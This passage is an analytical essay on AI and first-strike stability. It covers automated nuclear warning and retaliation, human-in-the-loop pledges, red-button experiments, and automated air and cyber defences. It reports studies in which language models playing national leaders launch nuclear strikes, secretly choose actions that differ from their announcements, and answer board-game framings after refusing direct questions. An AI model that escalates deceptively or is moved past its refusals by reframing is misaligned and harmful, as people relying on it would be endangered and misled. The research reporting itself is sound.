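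On balance, countermeasures make a safe first strike unlikely unless AI advances very fast. They do much less to prevent the fear of one, because a country cannot inspect its enemy's software to find out how many of its own submarines are still hidden. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that unjustified worries about a first strike might still make states quick to strike in a crisis. Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, similarly told the World Economic Forum (2018) that people who think they will lose if they hesitate may have "itchier trigger fingers".

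Some countermeasures make retaliation more certain but also raise the chance of an accident. A government that fears losing its communications may let junior officers launch missiles without orders from the capital, and one that fears losing its launchers may keep them moving at speed. Countermeasures such as decoys and quieter submarines avoid part of this trade-off because they protect weapons without loosening the government's control over them.

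### AI in warning and command systems

AI now plays a modest role in nuclear operations, as far as outsiders can tell. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon has used AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but also to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that intelligence, targeting and decision-support tools can shape what leaders believe about an attack, even if they aren't connected to a missile.

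American early-warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track launches, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to improve these systems. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that identifies missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of real launches, or detect odd readings that indicate a broken sensor.

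Such tools might have helped with some Cold War false alarms more than others. Software that looked for faulty equipment could have spotted the impossible numbers of June 1980, and comparing the 1983 signals with known launches might have shown that they were reflected sunlight. Pattern-matching software would have had more trouble rejecting the simulated attack of 1979, which was designed to look real. Checking directly with the sensors would have exposed it, as it did at the time.

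Real attacks are so rare that even with a very good filter, most alarms can still be false. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, and a real attack occurs on average once in a thousand years. A new filter removes 99% of the false alarms and never misses an attack. Over a thousand years, the system would still produce about ten false alarms and one real one, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. Yet officers might find an alarm very convincing if the system produced only about one a century.

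Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement. In a system with a good record, it could remove the kind of doubt that Petrov showed. Designers also have no data from real nuclear wars to train or test the software on. Biased inputs can make the problem worse, as with VRYAN, whose calculations reinforced what Soviet intelligence already suspected.

AI could give leaders more time by finding evidence of an attack sooner and analysing it faster. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) argues that unrestrained use of AI would instead shorten the time for human judgement, as militaries compete for what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage". Both effects are plausible. If software saves five minutes of analysis, a president can use them to ask questions, unless commanders use them to respond sooner. A government with secure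 submarines is more likely to give the president that time.

Gromyko's bombers over the Arctic would have taken hours to meet, but automated forces on both sides could leave people no time to decide. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), describes a "flash war" in which automated systems react to one another before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the stock market's 2010 "flash crash".

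### Threats that a machine would carry out

The Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on, radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If the system detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. In principle, such a system can reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who trust it expect retaliation even if they are killed. It also requires signs of an explosion, so a false report of incoming missiles would not be enough to trigger it.

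Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation. They asked British respondents to consider an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In every version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. He also explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, depending on the version either by his own decision or through an AI system that would launch automatically if it detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

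The reasoning comes from Schelling's work on brinkmanship. A threat to start a suicidal war is hard to believe if a leader can change his mind at the last moment, and easier to believe if he has handed the decision to a machine. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. When it was automated, 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled it.

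That experiment's wording stressed that a computer would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this emphasis in a second experiment with about 1,060 people and a third with 117 members of Parliament. All three experiments gave some support to the idea that automation makes threats more credible or effective, but the results were not consistent across every measure. Members of the public also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the members of Parliament did not.

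*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) concludes that governments may be tempted to build such systems despite the danger. But survey answers about an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real one. The respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to prove this to its enemy without revealing how to disable it.

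Unlike Dead Hand, the system in the experiment also fires when sensors report missiles or aircraft, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 could start a nuclear war with no officer like Petrov to question it. An opponent who understood this would have a strong reason to back down, which is the purpose of the threat. But if war already seemed likely, the opponent might also consider destroying the system first.

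### Pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have made some commitment to human control over their use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| Country | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | In May 2026, the Trump administration said it would always keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. |
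| Russia | In 2026, it said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. |
| China | In November 2024, it agreed with the United States on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. |
| United Kingdom | In 2022, it promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. |
| France | In 2022, it joined Britain and the United States in promising human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. |
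| India | In February 2026, it said that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. |
| Pakistan | It supports "meaningful human control" and urges all nuclear states to endorse it. |

The statements differ in scope. The American, British and French promise of 2022 covers the actions that inform a decision, so it could restrict AI in warning systems as well as in launching missiles. A US law for the 2025 fiscal year refers only to human action in carrying out the president's decisions. Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. No agreed definition exists, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

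A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would rule out the automated threat in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, if other countries could verify it. It would do less to prevent errors in the information those people receive. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people who call for a human in the loop usually have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov could doubt the computer because he had some idea of how it might fail and what a real attack would look like. An officer who receives a single high-confidence assessment, built from more data than anyone could read in the time available, may have no basis for doubting it.

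The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends independent reviews of how AI could cause accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. The Arms Control Association proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and holding technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Of these measures, giving up prompt retaliation would most reduce the harm from a false alarm, whether raised by a person or a machine. Governments are likely to accept it only if they believe enough of their weapons would survive an attack.

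## First-strike games played by people and by language models

Van Evera found only one weak historical case of leaders who feared that an enemy would attack out of fear. Experimenters can create that situation, and they can also remove the danger of being attacked to see whether people still strike.

### The red button

In *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), pairs of strangers decided whether to press a red button on their computer screens. According to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), which reports a replication, each player started with 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to act. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. A player could never earn more by pressing than if neither pressed, so the only material reason to press was to avoid the larger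 loss. Almost half of the players pressed.

Some players might have attacked out of spite, to finish with 1,400 yen against the other player's 500. To test this, the experimenters added a control condition in which only one player in each pair could attack. That player could finish ahead in the same way but had no attack to fear. Only one of 26 attacked. With a group that small, the true rate could be as high as 20%, but that is still far below the rate in the two-sided game, so most of the attacks in that game seem to have come from fear.

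Almost everyone who pressed did so within the first second, so a player who waited to see what the other did would usually be too late. Suppose each player is equally likely to be first when both press. If the other player presses with probability *p*, a player earns an average of 1,500 − 1,000*p* yen by holding back and 1,400 − 450*p* yen by pressing. Pressing is better if *p* is above 2/11, or about 18%.

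In the control condition, about 4% of players pressed when they had nothing to fear. If only such people had pressed in the two-sided game, everyone else would have done better on average by holding back. Unless the others who pressed were very averse to risk, they must have overestimated how spiteful people are or expected their opponents to press out of fear. The latter is Schelling's reciprocal fear, but the attack rates cannot show how common it was. With almost half of the players pressing, pressing was the better choice.

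Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied a longer game in which two players accumulated earnings over many rounds. In any round, either could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings, had much worse prospects and could not strike back. They found no pure nastiness among the players, but a strong fear of it. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, report that up to 80% of players in this game struck. Players who trusted each other were considerably less hostile.

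### What changed the attack rate

The 2017 replication made an attack less damaging. The 176 players, all students at Hokkaido University in Japan, each started with 1,000 yen, and a victim lost 500. Only 19% pressed the button (30% of the men and 5% of the women). The experimenters also grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students pressed the button just as often against members of their own group as against members of the other.

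In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) tested 399 students, some alone and some in groups of three that shared a button. Each person started with 500 yen. Pressing the button first to attack cost each person 100 yen, and being attacked cost 400. The students had five minutes to think beforehand, so being startled does not explain why some of them pressed.

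The researchers expected the most attacks from players who faced a group. The statistics they report imply these attack rates instead:

- 34% when one person faced a group;
- 42% when one person faced another;
- 44% when two groups faced each other;
- 72% when a group faced one person.

The researchers suggest that the groups may have attacked because they wrongly expected a lone opponent to attack out of fear. Lone players were in fact the least likely to do so. Another possible reason is that an attack cost a group 1,200 yen in total but a lone player 400. The experiment did not test either explanation.

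Players' moods can also affect whether they attack. *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) describes experiments by Nir Halevy in which each player received $3 if neither attacked. Otherwise, the first attacker received $2.50 and the other player 50 cents. Halevy put some players in a hopeful, happy or fearful mood beforehand. The hopeful players attacked 31% of the time, compared with 51% for the happy players, 49% for the fearful players and 50% for the control group.

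Players in this game attack because they fear being attacked, but a fearful mood made no difference. Recalling a frightening experience gives a player no new reason to think that the opponent will attack. When Halevy changed the actual risk of being attacked, players struck more often at the higher risk. Thinking about what makes other people trustworthy made them strike less.

The table compares the one-against-one games, using the same method as above to calculate when striking pays.

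| Experiment | Both hold back | First to strike | Victim | Striking pays if the chance of attack is above | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 500 yen | 18% | Almost 50% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 900 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 yen | 400 yen | 100 yen | 40% | 42% |
| Halevy, control group | $3 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

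Payoffs alone do not explain these rates. In both the Hokkaido game and Halevy's, striking was the better choice if the chance of attack was above one third, yet 19% of players struck in the Hokkaido game and 50% in Halevy's. The players came from different countries, and the Hokkaido instructions avoided words such as "attack", while Halevy's players saw a big red "attack" button. In a stag hunt, anything that changes what players expect of each other can change what they do. Attacking was the better choice at Halevy's control rate of 50%, but holding back would have been slightly better if everyone had attacked at the hopeful players' rate of 31%.

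### Rockets, secrecy and trade

Abbink and colleagues added an arms race to the first-strike game. Their 228 participants played in pairs for 13 rounds and earned a few Australian dollars in each of the first 12. In those rounds, a player could also spend a dollar on a "rocket". A strike cost $1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the opponent lost all past earnings and 90% of future ones. If the numbers were equal, both players suffered this loss, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did. Players who cared only about money would never have bought a rocket or struck.

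| Version of the game | Pairs in which somebody struck |
|---|---|
| Players start equal and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Players start equal and cannot see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players started equal and could see each other's rockets, they struck only if they were ahead. One player gained a lead in 17 pairs, and in nine of those the leader struck immediately. Hiding the rockets protected whoever was behind, because a striker who guessed wrong would also be ruined. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these players struck. Secrecy would give less protection against an opponent who could strike safely whatever the other side had.

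A half-rocket lead was dangerous because a single purchase could reverse it. Of the 21 strikes in the third version, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart, while most of the peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Such strikes partly resemble preventive war, since the leader had reason to fear being overtaken in a later round. Trade reduced the danger because a strike ended the income from it for both players. In each round, the pair could divide $7 if they agreed on the shares.

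Players did show a little spite. In the first version, three players struck in the last round, when a player with more rockets had nothing left to fear.

### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models played rival countries and wrote out their reasoning privately before each move. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, decided on a full nuclear attack against Purple, which had acquired nuclear weapons. Its stated aims were to neutralize the threat and establish Red's dominance in the region. GPT-3.5 did not mention an imminent attack by Purple in the published passage, so it was arguing for preventive war and domination rather than preemption.

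*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and could not model meaningful differences between opponents.

Payne, of King's College London, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In each game, the two players led nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

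In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and a ninth returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres.

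The following table gives the share of games in which each model reached three nuclear levels.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95% of games. This figure probably overstates how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons. Payne ranked the options by severity, and two of those above limited use are threats, so a model that only threatened the enemy's cities would still count as passing that level. The simulation also represented accidents by randomly making some nuclear moves more severe. These accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

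No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make models unwilling to give in, or that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring may also have discouraged concessions. Territory moved towards the side that took the more severe action, in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see which moves gained territory. The rules counted nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win.

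Most of these games were poor tests of reciprocal fear because one side's gain was the other's loss, and Payne gave one country in each game the role of aggressor. In Schelling's account, both sides do best if they keep the peace. Even under the games' conditions, GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond the mildest nuclear step.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

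In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use 17% of the time and lost all four games it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one.

In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. A player in that position has little reason to hold back, because the opponent has no turn left to retaliate.

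Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the content of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines had different stories, some of them more desperate. In one, Payne told the models that defeat would destroy their political system and that all options must be considered. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

### The first-strike scenario

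One of Payne's scenarios is directly about preemption. Payne told both models that they had credible evidence of preparations for a massive nuclear attack, perhaps within hours, and that the side that "strikes first will likely survive and dominate." A side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. The game could last up to 15 turns.

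Gemini launched its all-out attack in this scenario on turn 4 of a game against GPT-5.2, writing that the window for preemptive action was closing. GPT-5.2 also chose a final nuclear warning against Gemini, but a simulated accident turned it into an all-out attack.

Gemini's attack is weak evidence that the model is inclined to preempt, because Payne's prompt supplied most of the judgements that matter. A leader deciding whether to preempt has to estimate how likely an attack is and how much striking first would help. The prompt presented the attack as almost certain and striking first as the way to survive, then recommended a strike. On those assumptions, even a player who strongly prefers peace should attack. In the red-button game, a risk of 18% was enough to make pressing worthwhile.

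A strike under these instructions shows that a model accepted its briefing, but not how much evidence it would need before striking if it had to judge the danger for itself. Payne could have tested this by varying the strength of the intelligence reports between models, or between games played by the same model. The study also had no control condition in which the opponent could not attack, so it is hard to separate fear from a wish to win. By Gemini's own account, its opponent was already using nuclear weapons, so Gemini was escalating a nuclear war that had already begun.

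Restraint is more informative here, because a model has to go against the prompt to show it. In a game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could trigger the nuclear exchange it was trying to prevent. On turn 4 it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike. Claude was right to be sceptical, since Payne had given both sides the same warning before either moved. However, the prompt may have contributed to this scepticism, because it described the intelligence as highly reliable in one place and only moderately reliable in another. Claude later escalated and won, so its early caution was not a general refusal to fight.

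Payne adds that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of this scenario that had no enforced deadline. The scenario varies less in this comparison than in the one between open-ended and deadline games, but Payne does not say how many of these earlier rounds there were.

The simulated accidents resemble errors that might frighten a real opponent into a preemptive strike. Payne's prompt encouraged models to consider telling their opponents when an escalation was unintended, but no model did so on any of the 46 turns when accidents occurred. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human habit of blaming people's character for what their circumstances made them do. But the suspicion was often reasonable. Claude, for example, went beyond its announced intentions in 60% to 70% of its moves at the middle and upper levels of escalation. A model that admitted to an accident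 would also have had no way to prove it.

### Changing one condition at a time

Two later papers vary the conditions more systematically. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has models play a simple repeated game in which each side can gain from restraint but also has an incentive to strike. It then adds a third player, tells the models when the game will end, or lets them communicate.

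A known end date and a third player each made simultaneous escalation more common. The end-date result gives some support to Payne's finding about deadlines, from a design that changes fewer other things. Communication made mutual first strikes less common, and a larger share of the remaining wars had only one attacker. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which talking reassures peaceable sides but does not stop aggressors. The language models differed greatly in how warlike they were at the start, but the main effects held within each one. In the basic game, the models' written reasoning included arguments for striking first as a precaution and for keeping cooperation going because the end date was unknown. As in Payne's games, though, a side could gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, so not every strike came from fear.

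*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) removes the danger of retaliation. Two imaginary countries compete for a resource, and only the model's country has nuclear weapons. The researchers script the first nine rounds, in which the conflict escalates, and ask each of nine models to play only the tenth and final round. A nuclear strike destroys the opponent and wins the game.

This resembles the control condition in the red-button game, in which only one player could attack, but the payoffs are different. A player who pressed the button in that condition lost money, while a model that launches here wins. A launch therefore suggests that the model is trying to win or following the rules of the game, since it has no nuclear attack to fear.

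The experiment varies only the language of the prompt, and the paper's full title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to launch. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made a decision when the researchers presented the choice as a move in a board game.

### From games to governments and deployed systems

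In the laboratory, a player can pay 100 yen out of 1,500 for a first strike that is certain to remove the danger permanently. Governments seldom have such an option, and they can respond to fear in ways that the red-button game does not allow, such as asking for an explanation, checking a report with another source or moving their forces to safety. They also have to deal with allies, voters and surviving enemies afterwards. An attack rate of 50% among students therefore cannot be used to estimate how many international crises will end in war. Halevy thinks the experiments apply better to personal relationships than to decisions by governments and armies, where institutions and standard procedures may outweigh emotion.

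The experiments show that people who would leave a harmless stranger alone may attack one who can hurt them. This is better evidence about motive than about how often governments face a similar choice, which is a question for historians.

Language models can play many more games than people can, but their choices are even harder to interpret. Nobody dies in these games, and a model may treat a nuclear attack as a winning move, as a person might in a board game. Human experts in a war game face no real consequences either, so a model that made the same choices as they did might not choose as a president would. Payne notes that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence, and companies have since released newer models than the three in the study.

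A deployed system would also work under different conditions. Payne's models received a crisis as a few paragraphs of text and could choose anything from surrender to nuclear war. A system that helps defend a country or a computer network would receive sensor readings or network records, have a limited set of permitted responses and perhaps need a person's approval to act. Its developers might have trained it for that job. The same model could be more or less cautious in that role than in a game. To find out, its operators would have to test the whole system on realistic alarms, some of them false, and record how strong the evidence had to be before it acted.

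## AI-assisted defenders that respond within seconds

When software guards an airfield or a computer network, its effect on first strikes depends mainly on whether it is allowed to retaliate. If it can only stop attacks, a peaceful rival has little to fear from its mistakes, and an aggressive one is less likely to succeed. If it can also strike back within seconds, a false alarm could start a war, and a rival that expects this may strike first. With conventional weapons and computer networks, fast AI-assisted defence should therefore make first strikes less likely in most cases, as long as it does not retaliate automatically.

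### Blocking, isolating and striking back

A defender that detects an attack can respond in three main ways.

| Response | Examples | Result if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Shooting down a missile, discarding a malicious message | The defender wastes an interceptor or loses a harmless message |
| Isolating | Cutting a computer off from the network | The defender's own work stops until someone reconnects the machine |
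| Striking back | Bombing the launch site, disabling the server from which the attack seemed to come | Somebody who was keeping the peace suffers an attack |

A defender that blocks traffic or isolates systems by mistake mostly harms itself, while a mistaken counterstrike harms someone else. Of these responses, only the counterstrike gives a peaceful rival a reason to attack first, because the rival could remove the danger by destroying the defender's weapons or servers.

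Suppose a rival loses nothing if peace holds, 2 units of money and reputation if it strikes first and succeeds, 12 if it strikes first and fails, and 20 if the defender hits it by mistake. This rival would never attack a defender it trusted. Against a slow defender, its first strike would succeed 90% of the time, for an average loss of 3, so it will strike if it thinks the chance of a mistaken counterstrike is above 3 in 20, or 15%. A fast defence that cuts the first strike's chance of success to 30% raises the average loss to 9 and the threshold to 45%. If the defence can only block and isolate, the rival has no counterstrike to fear and no reason to attack.

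Automation can also make things worse in this example. Suppose it improves the defence only slightly, so that a first strike still works 80% of the time and the limit rises to 20%. If automatic retaliation also raises the chance of a mistaken counterstrike from 5% to 25%, which is above the limit, the rival will now attack.

Blocking and striking are harder to tell apart for weapons than for software. An air defence battery meant only to protect its owner can still hit an aircraft on a peaceful flight and kill its crew. A good defence can also worry a rival by making it safer for the owner to attack. Missile defences, for example, could stop a retaliation already weakened by a first strike.

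### What AI changes

AI can help a defender miss fewer attacks by comparing more sensor readings or network records than people could. This discourages first strikes, because an attacker can no longer count on going unnoticed.

A fast response reduces the gain from surprise even when an attack gets in. Suppose a malicious program starts on one computer and doubles the number it controls every five minutes, reaching 4,096 after an hour. Analysts who take half an hour to confirm the alarm and cut off the infected machines lose 64, while software that acts within ten seconds loses one. An attacker who expects to capture only one machine has much less reason to try.

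False alarms could become more or less common. Better software can catch the same share of attacks with fewer false alarms, but its owner may use the improvement to catch more attacks instead, as in the detector example based on Schelling's model. More false alarms do little harm to rivals if they only lead to blocking, so a defender can set a separate warning threshold for each response. It might discard a suspicious message on slight evidence but require near-certainty before attacking the apparent sender. If one alarm triggers every response, a threshold low enough for good blocking will be much too low for retaliation.

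A quick response also leaves less time to correct a mistake. Some false alarms clear up within a minute or two, when an aircraft turns or a second sensor reports. A defender that isolates a computer because of a false alarm causes an unnecessary interruption, but one that fires at aircraft or strikes back can kill people, and it gives others more reason to fear the system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

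During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system intercepted Iraqi missiles but also shot down two allied aircraft by mistake, killing three aircrew. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

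Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 flights. That error rate would look excellent in a laboratory, but real attacks were so rare that two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were against its own side.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where it had to distinguish missiles from many aircraft.

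The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's descent fitted the computer's criteria for such a missile, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic identification signal. A power failure had probably disabled its transponder without warning the crew.

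Fixing any of several other problems could have prevented the mistake. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery had not loaded one of the coalition's sets of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about nearby air traffic. They had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

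Commanders then added a delay by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone had to take a second look before a missile could launch. They left the system in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference created a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18.

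This safeguard included a delay and a human decision, and it failed because the officer did not know or did not remember what his order would do. An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought was unwarranted. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board adds that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. This is the closest of the three incidents to a preemptive attack, because the pilot struck a defensive system that seemed about to fire on the fighter. The pilot and the battery's crew were on the same side, and neither wanted to hurt the other.

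After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Missile attacks often leave too little time to ask, so according to Hawley, this effectively removed the system from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came. An automated defence that makes mistakes can therefore also fail because its owners stop trusting it and switch it off.

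The countries involved in these incidents were allies and could investigate together, so none of the incidents risked starting a war between them. If the Tornado had belonged to a neighbouring state that already feared an American attack, its government might have thought the shootdown was the start of one.

### What automated defences do now

Network defences already isolate machines without waiting for a person. Microsoft Defender, for example, can cut off a computer or disable a user's account when it detects an attack in progress, and an analyst can reverse either step later. Faster attackers add to the pressure to automate. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. The AI did 80–90% of the work and made thousands of requests, often several per second.

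Software can also repair the flaws that attackers exploit. In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between automated security systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real programs and patched 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch.

Physical defences are most automated where people would be too slow. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, describes systems on some armoured vehicles that automatically detect and intercept anti-tank rockets. Defences against drones have more time to respond and usually give people a larger role. The American Merops system, which Poland and Romania began to introduce in November 2025, launches small drones that chase other drones and can steer themselves with AI if jamming cuts their communications.

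There is much less public evidence of automated counterstrikes. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* about an NSA program in development called MonsterMind. He said it was meant to detect and block foreign cyberattacks as they began, and could fire back with no human involved. Snowden objected that attackers often send their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. The agency has not confirmed the program, and Snowden's account does not establish that it was ever put into service.

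Japan's 2025 law on active cyber defence allows counterstrikes but involves people in approving them. The police and the armed forces may disable a server being used to attack Japan, normally after an independent commission agrees.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders in cyber and electronic warfare will inevitably leave people out of decisions, because attackers will operate at machine speed. This is a good argument for automatic blocking but a weak one for automatic retaliation, which can often wait a day without losing its value. The exception is a strike that would stop an attack already under way, such as disabling a server sending commands to thousands of infected machines. Even then, a defender that can isolate its own machines may not need to disable the server within seconds.

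### The case for fast and patient defence

Fast defenders can remove the advantage of a surprise attack, which is the strongest reason to welcome them. If an air base can shoot down nearly every incoming missile and a network can contain an intrusion within seconds, an attacker gains little by going first. It also has less reason to fear that its opponent will rush to attack. In 2003, Iraqi missiles achieved nothing against the areas that Patriot defended.

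Automated forces can also be built to withstand a first strike. A navy can lose an uncrewed patrol boat without losing any sailors, and a company can restore a wiped server from a copy kept offline. Spare machines and backup copies give a government time to find out what happened instead of acting on the first alarm, much as armour would for the householder in Schelling's burglar example.

Fear also does not make a machine more likely to fire, so software with a fixed warning threshold would break the cycle of nervousness Schelling described, as long as its owner does not lower the threshold when a crisis begins.

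Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, and that an accident matters if it hurries someone into a decision. For example, keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times might cause more accidents, but it could still make accidental war less likely, because a country with bombers safely in the air has less need to react to an ambiguous warning. Similarly, a network defence that wrongly isolates a hundred computers a day may still be unlikely to start a war.

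Schelling also cautioned that detecting attacks sooner competes for money with building forces that can survive an attack without warning. Such forces make both sides less hasty. For a network, this is an argument for paying for backups before a faster counterattack.

The optimistic case depends on the attacker knowing that the defence works. Egyptian officers in 1967 misjudged how much damage an Israeli first strike could do, and an attacker could similarly underestimate a secret defence. But if the defender reveals too much, the attacker can more easily find a way around the defence. The defender can partly avoid this by demonstrating results, such as intercepting test missiles in public, without explaining how the software works.

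### When both sides react quickly

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) argues that automated weapons would increase the pressure to strike first. A state facing forces that can act at machine speed would fear a sudden, perhaps decisive attack that left it little time to respond. Laird also worries that weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity could treat restraint as weakness, and attack harder if the other side slowed its operations to give diplomats a chance.

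Laird's argument applies mainly to weapons that can attack, including swarms of drones that could destroy radars and command posts. It also applies to a defensive system if that system can attack, or if an opponent can't tell whether it is meant for attack or defense. A system that can only intercept missiles over its own territory can't carry out the sudden attack that Laird describes.

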